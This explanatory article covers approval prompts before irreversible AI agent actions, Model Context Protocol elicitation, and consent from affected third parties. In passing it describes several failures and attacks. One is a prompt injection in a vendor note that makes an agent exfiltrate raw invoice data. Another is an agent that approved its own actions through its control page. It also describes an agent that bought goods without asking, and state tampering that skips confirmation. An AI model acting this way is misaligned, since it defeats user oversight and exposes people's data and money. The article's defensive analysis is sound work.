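# Asking people before an AI agent takes an irreversible action, and the problem of consent from several parties

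## What happens when an agent stops to ask

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that another program offers, such as searching an inbox, changing who can see a document or paying an invoice. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can change things without a person acting on its output, and some of the changes are permanent. As a safeguard, the software usually pauses before a call with outside consequences, shows the user what the agent is about to do, and waits for a yes or a no.

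Agents of this kind are now ordinary consumer products. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month; access had previously required a $100 plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that Dots can send email and make purchases unprompted through any accounts the user connects. These actions involve email recipients and sellers who did not set up the agent.

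In a hypothetical case, Ana tells her agent to close an old project workspace, an online folder with its own members and settings. Closing it permanently deletes its files. Ben co-owns the workspace, and the files include personal records of Carla, a former client of Ana and Ben. A storage company hosts all of it. All four parties could gain or lose from the single call the agent is about to make.

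### Where the pause can fall

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to other software. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application that the user sees the "host". The host keeps the conversation, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's decisions about what to allow. It contains one or more clients, each of which talks to exactly one server, the program that offers the tools. The host and its clients work as one program when they ask the user something, so they can together be called "the client". In Ana's case, the client is her assistant app and the server belongs to the storage company.

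A tool call is a short structured message from client to server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out its format, in which the message carries the name of a tool and the arguments for it. Without the version and identification fields, Ana's call might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "close_workspace",
    "arguments": { "workspace_id": "old-project" }
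  }
}
```

The model chooses the tool and fills in the arguments. The client sends the message, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which picks its next step.

A client can pause before it sends anything. The protocol recommends but does not require that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and that they show the tool's inputs before sending them so the user can catch accidental or malicious data leaks. The design of the interaction is left to whoever builds the client, so products differ. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its Work agent stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar default, in which a human must approve any write action, but the person who builds the agent can change that setting.

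The server can also pause the call after receiving it. It returns a list of the input it still needs instead of a finished result. The protocol calls this request elicitation. The client collects the answers and sends the call again with them attached. The server's question can include facts that the client lacks. For example, the storage company's server could show Ana how many files are in the workspace, or that the workspace has a second owner.

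The latest a system can pause is at the commit point, the last moment when it can still withhold an effect. This may come well after the call. The storage company's server might mark the workspace as closed, queue the purge and report success to the agent, while the files survive until the purge runs that night. An approval gate is a check that holds an action until the required approval arrives. Placing the gate at the commit point helps because little can change between the check and the effect. However, the call about to take effect might not be the one Ana approved earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, guard against this by tying each approval to the exact arguments that the reviewer saw. Their design takes those arguments from a recording of the agent's actual calls, because an agent's own description of its work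 can be wrong.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Whether a pause is worth the interruption depends largely on how hard a mistake would be to repair. An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects, or when undoing them would be too expensive or have to happen too soon to help the people affected. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and assessing it includes considering how much loss would remain after the best available repair and who would bear it.

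| Action | What undoing takes | Time window | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Nothing works once the recipient has read it; the sender can only correct or apologise | A few seconds, if the mail program delays sending | Falls on anyone whom the message exposes or misleads |
| Deleting a file into a 30-day bin | A click by someone with access | 30 days | None if someone restores the file in time; afterwards, everyone who needed it |
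| Making a payment that has settled | The payee's cooperation, or a successful dispute | Depends on the payee and on the payment method's rules | Fees and delay for the payer; lost goods for a seller who has already shipped |
| Purging the workspace | A copy that somebody happened to keep | None | Everyone who relied on the files |

The payment may be less serious than it looks, because money is interchangeable and a full refund puts the payer nearly back where they started. But the payer needs someone else to issue the refund. An email has no equivalent of a refund. If it discloses someone's diagnosis to a colleague, the sender may be somewhat embarrassed, but the person with the diagnosis suffers the lasting harm.

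The same action can be reversible for one person and irreversible for another, because a bin with a time limit helps only the people who know they can still restore their files. Suppose Ana's workspace did have a 30-day bin, she closed the workspace on the first of the month, and Ben came back from a trip on the twenty-second. He would have about eight days to notice and restore his files. If he opened the workspace only once a quarter and nobody told him, the deletion would probably be final for him, even though Ana could have reversed it with a click on any day that month.

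Software labels do not yet show well whether an action can be reversed. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project describes four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool. One marks a tool as destructive, meaning that it removes or overwrites something rather than only adding to it. Sending an email is additive, but the sender cannot get the message back. Moving a file to a bin is destructive in the ordinary sense, though easy to reverse. Clients must also treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

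### Approval, authorization and consent

A yes on a screen can stand for an approval, an authorization or consent. An approval is a person's recorded yes to a proposed action. An authorization is a finding, under rules set beforehand, that an action may go ahead. Consent is an informed and voluntary yes from someone entitled to give or refuse it. The three often occur together, as when someone tells an agent to delete their own holiday photographs, reads the prompt and clicks yes. But each can exist without the others.

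In OpenAI's workspace agents, the request for human approval is separate from access, which depends on the app's settings and on permissions in the system that holds the data. An employee could approve an edit to a document that her account can only read. The log would then contain an approval, but the document system would still refuse the edit. The document's owner, whose approval would have counted as consent, would know nothing about it.

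If an agent's builder has turned off the confirmation prompt, the agent can act on authorization alone. For example, an agent with write access to a shared calendar could move a meeting overnight without the user or any of the invitees agreeing to the change.

Consent can exist without approval or authorization. For example, a former customer might phone a company and ask it to erase her file, understanding what she will lose. If nobody records her request and the company's retention rule forbids deletion for another year, she has still consented, but a program that looked for an approval or an authorization would find neither.

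Hossain and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an action can pass the checks and get the user's approval even though the user had forbidden it. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Partway through, a vendor's note with planted instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the user has already accepted the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. If the user clicks yes, the call is approved and passes every check on that single call, but the user has not consented to sending the raw rows because they don't know the file contains them.

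A check can catch this only if it looks further back than the call. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces a file to the data it came from and compares the combined effect with the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, where the record has gaps, "unknown". In the stricter configuration they tested, an unknown blocks the action just as a violation does. This fixes the authorization problem, because the rule "summary totals only" now applies to the attachment. But the user had stated that rule, and Ben and Carla have had no chance to state any restrictions of their own.

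### Who sees Ana's prompt

The agent acts on Ana's authority, so she is its principal. An affected party is anyone whose property, data, money or legal position an action changes, whether or not they use the agent. Ana is also an affected party, because her own files will be deleted too, but she chose the deletion and has presumably saved what she wants to keep.

Ben has a stake because some of the work in the workspace is his, and he may have no other copy. He may also not mind losing it, which the agent could find out by sending him a short message.

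The records contain Carla's data, and she could want them kept or deleted. She may need them as evidence in a dispute over the old project, or she may have asked for their deletion months ago, in which case the purge is overdue. Ana and the agent can't tell which is true from the action itself, so neither can safely answer for her by guessing what a reasonable person would want.

The storage company has a stake in its contract and legal position, but little interest in what the files contain. It carries out the purge, may have promised its customers to keep data for a set period, and will receive Ben's complaint if he wants his files back. Having something at stake does not settle whether the law entitles any of these parties to a say.

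An ordinary prompt reaches only one of the four, Ana. Her screen shows the name of the tool, the workspace and two buttons. The protocol directs confirmation prompts to "the user", and any question the storage company's server sends during the call also goes to her through the same client. In product documentation, too, the user gives the approval. Mistral promises that "nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it", where "you" is the person who delegated the work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the example of an agent that notices a price cut on a television its user has bought and starts a refund request "once you approve". According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what the agent can do on its own, review its work and can pause it at any time. These controls are useful to Ana, but Ben has none of them.

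Even Ana is less well placed to answer than the prompt suggests. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March 2026 meeting in Valencia where thirty experts discussed the risks of agents. It sets out what human oversight needs beyond a person who is nominally "in the loop". That person must have the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating, contesting and remedying a decision. Ana can intervene, because answering no would stop the call. She only partly understands the situation, because a workspace name does not remind her of Carla's records. The server authorizes her account to close the workspace, but that leaves open whether she may give up Ben's files. The prompt also gives Ben and Carla no way to contest her answer.

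One possible remedy is cross-party consent, meaning consent to one action from several people or organisations, each entitled to a say. But someone must first know whom to ask, and the protocol's design leaves that information in separate places. The host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context it needs, which protects Ana's privacy. Her client therefore has her reason for wanting the workspace closed but may have no record of Ben, whom the storage company's records list as co-owner. Carla's name may appear only inside the files, which neither program has to open to delete them.

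## How the Model Context Protocol asks for input during a tool call

The Model Context Protocol introduced elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question during a tool call, in June 2025. It added a second mode of elicitation that November and redesigned the exchange of messages in July 2026. The details of how elicitation works matter for irreversible actions because they largely determine who can answer a question and how long the answer remains valid.

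They also affect a lot of software. The Model Context Protocol's main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for communication between agents and the programs people use them in, bases its elicitation on the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol.

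### From a form to a retried call

In the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server could ask the user for input only through a form. During a tool call, the server sent the client a short message and a description of the fields it needed. The client displayed the form, the user filled it in, and the server continued the call. The protocol prohibited servers from requesting sensitive information this way.

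That rule left developers without a safe way to ask for things many tools need. Barbettini and Dawson (2025), in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, list passwords, API keys (the passwords that programs use), permission to use an account with another company, and payments. They warn that without a standard route, developers would resort to insecure workarounds such as asking for an API key in an ordinary form. They proposed URL mode, which the Model Context Protocol added alongside forms in November 2025 (*Elicitation*, 2025). The server sends a web address, the user opens it in a browser, and whatever they type there bypasses the client.

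The July 2026 version kept both modes but changed how servers and clients exchange questions and answers. A server now ends the call with a result marked "input required", and the client retries the call with the answer. Previously, the server sent a question and waited. Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026), in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, proposed the change partly because few remote servers used the old design. They describe adoption as "very low or blocked" for many of these servers and attribute this to the difficulty of operating the design.

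Supabase, a company that hosts databases, found elicitation hard to support because its server kept no memory between requests, according to its head of product in the Model Context Protocol release post. The new version would let its tools confirm with the user before running a query that deletes data. So at least some developers left out confirmation before deletions because of how their servers ran, whether or not they thought it was useful.

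### Closing the workspace, message by message

Ana's client starts by sending the `close_workspace` call shown earlier, now numbered 1 so that it can match the reply. The storage company's server looks up the workspace and decides that it needs a confirmation. Without the fields for the protocol version and the server's identity, its reply is:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
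    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_close": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Permanently delete 212 files? This workspace has 2 owners.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
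      }
    },
    "requestState": "k7Qx...9fA"
  }
}
```

This reply finishes request 1. The `inputRequests` field holds one or more questions, each under a label that the server chose. The `requestState` field holds whatever text the server needs to resume. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the client must return this text unchanged and must not try to read it.

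The client now shows Ana the form. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* requires it to make clear which server is asking, to offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and to let her change her answers before it sends them. The protocol has three response actions, "accept", "decline" and "cancel", but a server needs to distinguish at least five outcomes:

| What Ana does | What the client sends back | What a careful server does |
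|---|---|---|
| Ticks the box and submits | `accept`, with `confirm` true | Closes the workspace |
| Submits with the box empty | `accept`, with `confirm` false | Keeps the workspace, because "accept" only means that she submitted the form |
| Presses the decline button | `decline` | Keeps it, and perhaps offers to archive it |
| Closes the dialog | `cancel` | Keeps it, and may ask again later |
| Walks away | Nothing | Keeps it, and does not count on hearing more |

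If Ana ticks the box, the client repeats the original call under a new number and attaches her answer and the state:

```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "close_workspace",
    "arguments": { "workspace_id": "old-project" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_close": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirm": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k7Qx...9fA"
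  }
}
```

The server checks the state, reads the answer and closes the workspace. Its last message has the result type "complete":

```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Workspace closed." }]
  }
}
```

If it still lacked something, it could return "input required" again and the client would go through another round.

### Why the server stopped waiting

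A large service runs many copies of its server program, and a load balancer sends each incoming request to one of them. Under the old design, copy A might receive Ana's call, open a connection to her client and send the question over it. Her answer came back as a separate request, which the load balancer could send to copy B while copy A was still waiting for the answer.

Roth and colleagues describe two ways around this, both with drawbacks. The copies can share a database, but that is expensive for a simple tool, the whole service then depends on it, and someone has to decide when to delete unanswered questions. Or the load balancer can send everything from one client to the same copy, which spreads the work unevenly and loses the call if that copy fails. Either way, a connection and a paused program must stay in place until the user answers, which might happen in "days or months, or maybe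 even never". *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) adds that network equipment cuts off idle connections and that a routine software update can shut down the copy running the paused program.

With return and retry, nothing stays open while Ana thinks, and any copy can handle her answer, but the code is more awkward. A developer could previously write a tool as one function that paused for an answer and continued from the same line. Now the function ends at the question and starts again from its first line when the retry arrives. Roth and colleagues concede that this style is "less appealing". They considered supporting both styles but decided against it because a developer who began with a single process would have to rewrite the tool to run it on several.

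The restart is dangerous if the function does anything permanent before it asks. Suppose `close_workspace` removes the other members, emails them a notice, and then asks Ana to confirm. If she says yes, the function runs again from the top and Ben gets a second email. If she says no, he has already lost access. If she shuts her laptop without answering, no retry arrives, and the workspace stays half closed because nothing prompts the server to repair it.

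According to the Model Context Protocol's PHP SDK documentation, everything before a question must be safe to repeat, and side effects belong after the last question. Counting files is safe to repeat, while sending email or charging a card usually isn't. Roth and colleagues give an example that follows this rule, in which a user marks a software bug as resolved. The server asks how it was resolved, and the user picks "Duplicate", so the server asks which bug it duplicates. The first answer is carried in the state during the second round, and the server changes the bug's record only when it has both answers.

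A server must not send a question to a client that has not declared support for it. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)* documentation for the C# SDK also notes that a server without sessions cannot question a client that uses an older version of the protocol. When the server can't ask, the developer must choose between refusing the deletion and carrying it out unconfirmed. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, recommends a clean refusal when a destructive operation depends on the answer. That seems right for the workspace, since Ana can still close it on the storage company's website.

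### Letting the client carry the state

A server that keeps no record of its own question has to rely on the state the client sends back, which the client could have altered. Körbächer gives the example of a file deletion. The server's state records that the call is at step 1 and lists three files. A hostile client changes the step to 2 and substitutes a different file, so the server skips the confirmation and deletes the wrong file.

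The Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers to protect the state against tampering wherever it affects authorization, access to resources or the program's logic. In practice, the server signs or encrypts the state with a key that only it holds, and rejects any state that fails the check. The protocol also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. The server would then reject state from Ana's call if another user sent it, or if it came with a request to close a different workspace.

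None of this stops a client from sending the same valid retry twice before the expiry time. A second purge of the same workspace would find nothing to delete, but a second payment of the same invoice would cost money. To guarantee that an approval works only once, the server must keep a list of used approvals, which brings back some of the storage that the redesign was meant to avoid.

The seal also protects only the server's text. Ana's client writes her answer in a separate field, and it could fill in `"confirm": true` without showing her anything. The sample client in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* documentation for Python does something similar for convenience. When asked which region a database should live in, it always accepts and answers "eu-west-1". A properly built client will ask Ana, but an "accept" alone doesn't prove that a human answered.

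The redesign frees the server from waiting, but an answer still fails if it arrives after the expiry time. The Python SDK gives the user 600 seconds per round by default, and Caldeira's demonstration, which asks an operator to confirm a destructive database change, allows five minutes. With limits like these, if Ana comes back after an hour, her client has to start the call again and she gets a new question. That is a minor nuisance for her, and the new question will describe the current workspace. A server can allow weeks instead, but an approval may then be out of date before anyone uses it.

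When a tool asks through the Python SDK's built-in helper, the server also compares the question Ana saw with the one it would ask now, and asks again if they differ. If Ben adds a file while Ana is reading, she gets a second prompt that mentions 213 files, which is sensible before a permanent deletion. But in a busy workspace, the number could change every round until the client gives up, by default after ten rounds. The documentation therefore advises developers to build questions from the call's arguments and avoid live data. Here the arguments contain only the workspace's name, so a question built that way would leave out the number of files and owners, which Ana most needs to see.

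### Jobs that outlast a call

The protocol's optional Tasks extension lets a server ask for input partway through a long job, such as purging a large workspace, which might take hours. The server answers the first call with a task identifier, and the client checks on the task from time to time. When the server needs input, it sets the task's status to "input required" and lists its questions. The client sends the answers in a separate update message, and the job continues without a restart.

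*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) is designed to replace an experimental version that had a "blocking trap". When a client saw that a task needed input, it had to make another call to receive the question, and that call stayed open until the whole task had finished. Tasks were supposed to avoid such long connections, but the client needed one whenever a person had to answer.

Tasks suit slow answers better than retried calls do. A server can keep a task alive for any length of time, and the client can see each task's lifetime. But the server must store the task reliably before returning its identifier, and must check on every later request that the client is allowed to access the task. The client must support the extension and should save the identifier in case the client crashes.

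If Ana cancels a task during the purge, the deletion may still finish. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancellation but does not have to stop the work. A "cancel" button during the purge is therefore a poor substitute for asking beforehand. Chang and McCaffrey recommend that a server settle any questions it has about the original call before it creates a task, which is also the safer order for a deletion.

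### Forms the client can read and pages it cannot

A form passes through the client, which can check the answers, log them and show every server's questions in the same style. The protocol allows only flat forms, whose fields can be text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes or choices from a list, but cannot contain other fields. In the June 2025 version, the stated reason for this limit was to make clients easier to build, but in the current version it is to simplify the experience for users.

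A flat form is enough for "delete 212 files?" but too limited for a more detailed question. The server could list the files and let Ana tick the ones to keep, but it couldn't give her a table in which each file has an owner, a date and its own choice between keeping, deleting and handing over to Ben. It could describe all this in the message text, but few people would read it there. Forms also support default values, which clients should pre-fill if they can. The boolean example in the specification defaults to false, but a server could set the default to true, and Ana would find the deletion already ticked.

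URL mode has no such limits, because the page belongs to the server. The storage company could show a full inventory with Ben's files marked, and ask Ana to log in again before she confirms. But her client can't see what happens on the page. When the client reports "accept" for a URL request, Ana has only agreed to open the page. She may then read the inventory and change her mind. The server has to use the returned state or its own records to work out whether she finished. The November 2025 version included a notice that told the client when the user was done. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the July 2026 version removed that notice, and the client now finds out by retrying the call.

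Links also carry risks, so the Model Context Protocol sets rules for them. The client must show Ana the full address and get her agreement before opening it. It must not load the page in advance, and must open it in a way that prevents both the client and the model from inspecting the page. Servers should not put clickable links in forms. Barbettini and Dawson explain that strictly separating links from forms lets a client refuse to display any link that appears in the wrong place.

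The choice of mode affects who holds the evidence of an approval. If the server asks through a form, Ana's client has a copy of the question and her answer. If it asks through a web page, the client only has her agreement to visit an address, and the storage company has the detailed record if she later disputes the deletion. But a web page also makes it harder for a faulty client to submit an answer she didn't give, because the server collects the answer from her browser.

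### Why Ben cannot answer

Both modes direct the question to Ana. Each request contains a mode and a message, plus a description of the form's fields in form mode or an address in URL mode. Neither type of request has a field for who should answer, a second approver, a deadline or a quorum (a rule that accepts an action once a set number of named approvers agree). The server can put an expiry time in the state, but the client must not read the state, so it can't tell Ana how long she has unless the server includes the deadline in the message.

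The server can ask several questions at once, and in a task it can accept some answers while it waits for the rest. Each question has a label that distinguishes it from the others but doesn't direct it to a particular person, so asking several questions isn't a way to collect approvals from several people. If a server labeled one question "ana" and another "ben", both would still appear on Ana's screen.

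The Model Context Protocol requires a server to tie each elicitation request to one client and one user. Since July 2026, a server may ask for input only while it is handling a request from that client. The protocol's announcement gives the reason: "A user is never prompted out of nowhere". When Ana's call reaches the storage company, the server therefore cannot ask Ben, because his client has sent no request.

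Ana can't get around this by having the server send her a link to a web page and forwarding it to Ben, because a rule against phishing stops her. The rule prevents an attack in which an attacker asks a harmless server to connect an outside account, receives a link, and tricks another user of the same server into opening it. The victim grants access, thinking that the connection is for their own use, but the server files that access under the attacker's name, which lets the attacker use the victim's account.

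To prevent this, the server must verify that the person who completes the page also made the call that produced it. A typical check compares the account logged in to the browser with the account behind the original call. When Ben opens Ana's link, he is logged in as himself but the call came from Ana's account, so the server must reject him. The server cannot distinguish Ana's honest request for a second opinion from the attack. If Ben used Ana's browser instead, he would pass the check, but the server would record his answer as hers.

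The check makes sense for passwords and account access, where the result should belong to whoever started the call. A co-owner's approval has to belong to someone else. The storage company can still ask Ben, but it has to build the process outside elicitation:

1. Look up in its own records who must agree, and whether one owner is enough or both are needed.
2. Store the proposed closure with its exact arguments and a deadline.
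3. Contact Ben by email or in its own app, with a link to a page where he logs in as himself and sees what the closure would delete.
4. Record the answer under Ben's name, and drop the closure if he refuses or the deadline passes.
5. Check that nothing important has changed since the approvals, and then close the workspace once.

Ana's client needs a reply while Ben's answer is pending. A task works better than the other options because it can stay in the "working" status for three weeks with a note that reads "Waiting for Ben". "Input required" doesn't fit, because Ana can't supply Ben's answer. Returning only a `requestState` makes the client try again later, but the Model Context Protocol's Python client pauses for at most a quarter of a second between such attempts and stops after ten rounds, so it would wait about two seconds, plus network time.

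Ben could also answer through his own agent. If the server offered a tool such as `review_closures` and Ben's client called it, the server would be handling a request from Ben and could properly ask him to confirm. But someone would first have to tell him to make the call. Carla is harder to include, because she may have no account with the storage company.

Companies that build such a process will each do it differently. The note on the task is free text, so Ana's client can display it, but no standard field shows how many approvals are missing or whether Ben has seen the request.

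## The case for asking the user before each irreversible action

The simplest view is that an agent should stop before each irreversible action and ask its user for approval. OpenAI, Mistral and a team at Microsoft Research have all built agents that work in roughly this way. The Model Context Protocol also sends every question to the person who runs the agent.

### Why the user is the one to ask

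Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues made an early argument for this view in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which OpenAI published in 2023. They wrote that "some decisions may be too important for users to delegate to agents", even when a mistake is unlikely. Their example is a large, irreversible payment.

One reason to ask users first is that they know what they meant. Shavit and colleagues imagine someone who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Instructions nearly always leave something out, because people don't want to explain everything about their situation, so the agent has to guess. A user asked to approve the flight would have spotted the wrong guess at once.

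Errors also build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. Checking every step would defeat the purpose of delegating, but the user can still correct most mistakes until one of them leads to a permanent action. A prompt just before that action can also let the user catch earlier errors that show up in the proposed action.

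Stopping the agent later is no substitute for asking first, because an action such as a purge may already have begun. Mistral gives users of its Work agent a stop button but tells them to "consider it as done" if an action has already reached the outside system.

Asking also makes it clearer who is responsible. In the cheesecake case, the model's developer, the company that deployed the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. A user who saw the flight and approved it can hardly blame the airline. Holding the user responsible is fair only if they could understand what they were approving, and Shavit and colleagues describe giving users enough context as a key challenge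 for companies that deploy agents.

### From a proposal to product rules

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser. The *Operator System Card* describes a policy that ranked actions by the potential harm "to the user or others" and by how easily someone could reverse the outcome. Operator was supposed to ask before it made a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event. OpenAI barred it from trading stocks altogether.

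The safeguard soon failed. In February 2025, the NZ Herald published a reporter's account of Operator buying eggs without asking for confirmation. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it was working out why Operator occasionally did not ask.

Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, used a model that OpenAI had trained to ask before it finalized actions that "affect the state of the world". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, about the same as Operator. OpenAI believes the true rate is higher because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. For critical actions, the rate was 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for payments and changes to who can access a document. These figures don't measure how often the agent asked needlessly or whether users gave good answers. OpenAI has since withdrawn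 the product, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*.

Users can choose how often ChatGPT asks before it uses a connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking before it reads anything to never asking. A setting called "Allow low-risk actions" lets routine actions through, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. An action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo, so even an easily reversed action can trigger a prompt.

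OpenAI's rule for purchases is stricter. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a payment feature for OpenAI's Dots agents. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number for the agent to use, only after the user approves. This is safer than training a model to ask, since an agent that skipped the question would have no token to pay with. The scan is also much better evidence that a person answered than the bare "accept" that a Model Context Protocol client sends.

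According to Fortune (2026), Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first. OpenAI applies the same idea to other work. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an early tester whose agent noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and "sent it after his approval". While such an agent looks for ways to help in the background, it uses read-only tools.

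Developers who build their own agents can use a ready-made confirmation step. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* uses the example of an assistant that handles employees' leave. The developer lets it look up a leave balance without asking but requires confirmation before it books, changes or cancels leave. The developer can also choose "return of control", which shows the employee an editable form instead of a yes-or-no choice. An employee who sees that the leave starts on a Sunday by mistake can correct the date. The application, rather than the agent, then submits the request, so it has to check the employee's edits, such as a change from three days to 100.

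### How ActionGuard decides when to ask

All of these designs need a way to identify which actions the agent should ask about. Microsoft Research published its method in detail, along with the code. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Before each action, a component called ActionGuard checks a label that the developer has given to that type of action.

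| Developer's label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve or reject it |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action runs without a question |

The middle label is necessary because the same type of action can have very different effects. One click opens a menu and another places an order. For these cases, ActionGuard sends the proposed action and the history of the task to a language model that acts as a judge. The judge's instructions tell it to consider whether the action could:

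1. have real-world consequences for the user's safety or security
2. cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo
3. affect privacy, the integrity of data or the state of the system
4. affect other users or outside parties in a significant way.

If the answer to any of these is yes, the user must approve the action. The judge should also choose to ask when it is unsure. It replies with one word, YES or NO.

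Suppose Ana's agent used this system and called the `close_workspace` tool. If the developer had labeled that tool "always irreversible", the system would prompt Ana without consulting the judge. If the developer had wrongly labeled it "never irreversible", the files would be gone before anyone had reviewed the action.

If the agent used the storage company's website instead, the judge would assess each click. It should let the agent open the settings page without asking Ana, then stop it at the button that closes the workspace. If the page listed Ben as an owner, the judge would have a second reason to stop the agent, under the fourth criterion. But the judge's one-word reply would not include that reason, so Ana might have to approve or reject the click without being told about Ben.

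### What Microsoft measured

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in four ways, but none measured how often the judge chooses correctly. For the standard benchmarks, they ran the agent alone and approved all its actions automatically, so those scores can't show whether ActionGuard works.

A test with a simulated user supports the idea that users have knowledge an agent lacks. An agent working alone completed 30.3% of 162 research tasks. It completed 51.9% when it could consult a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task. The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. However, the simulated user was a language model, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The gain also came from help with the work, not from judging whether an action should go ahead.

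The team also watched twelve people use the system for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Several wanted to approve actions they considered high risk, such as payments, emails and subscriptions. Six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more prompts than strictly necessary. Four wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting, which is roughly what the editable form in AWS's design provides. Because the study had only twelve participants, all new to the system, it is better evidence of what people find annoying than of what keeps them safe.

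In the security test, the team tried 24 attacks, such as web pages with hidden instructions to leak the user's private keys. None succeeded against the default setup. The agent stopped and asked the user in many cases, but in others a different safeguard prevented the harm. For example, when told to print the system's settings, which can contain passwords, the agent did so, but nothing leaked because its isolated environment contained no secrets.

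With the safeguards switched off, some attacks worked, including one in which the agent logged in to its own control page and approved its own actions. An approval gate therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. The results support using several safeguards together, but they don't show how much ActionGuard contributed. The attacks mainly targeted the user's own machine and accounts, so the results also show little about actions that harm someone else.

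These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and agents now make fewer mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as unauthorized transactions or losing data. Approval becomes less necessary for catching such errors as models improve, but Mozannar and colleagues expect people to stay involved to preserve "human agency" and to resolve ambiguities that nobody foresaw. If Ana hasn't decided whether to keep her old files, even a perfectly reliable agent couldn't infer her preference.

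### Keeping the questions rare

One objection is that people stop reading prompts when they get too many. Shavit and colleagues themselves warned in 2023 that a user who must approve many decisions has less time to consider each one, and that approval could become a "rubber stamp". They mention a minimum review time for high-stakes actions as one remedy.

Their broader answer is to ask less often. For most actions, the agent can keep a log that the user checks later, as long as those actions are easier to reverse than the ones that need prior approval. Suppose Ana's agent reads 40 files, renames 12, moves five to a 30-day bin and then permanently closes the workspace. Asking before every change would produce 18 prompts, with the important one last. Asking only before closing the workspace would produce one prompt, which Ana would be much more likely to read.

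Current products often ask before reversible actions too. Mistral's agent asks before it creates an issue in Linear, a project-tracking tool, although someone could delete the issue a moment later. This is probably because software can detect that an action will change something much more easily than it can detect whether the change is permanent. ActionGuard's instruction to ask when in doubt also adds confirmation prompts.

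Companies let users allow some kinds of action in advance, which reduces the number of approval requests, but they are more cautious about serious actions. Mistral advises users to keep approving deletions one at a time until they are confident in the connection. OpenAI doesn't offer its "Always allow" button for actions that need additional safety review.

### Answering for other people

OpenAI's Operator policy and Microsoft's judge both treat harm to others as a reason to ask, but both direct the question to the user. This implies that users are responsible for what their agents do to other people, as they would be with any other tool.

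One reasonable defence of that position is that Ana could close the workspace on the storage company's website without consulting Ben, so it would be odd to hold her agent to a stricter rule. If closing a shared workspace should require both owners' consent, the company can impose that rule on everyone, whether or not they use an agent. Ana may also know that Ben has his own copies, and if she doesn't, she can phone him before she answers the agent. Involving Ben automatically would slow down every shared task and could reveal plans that Ana wanted to keep private.

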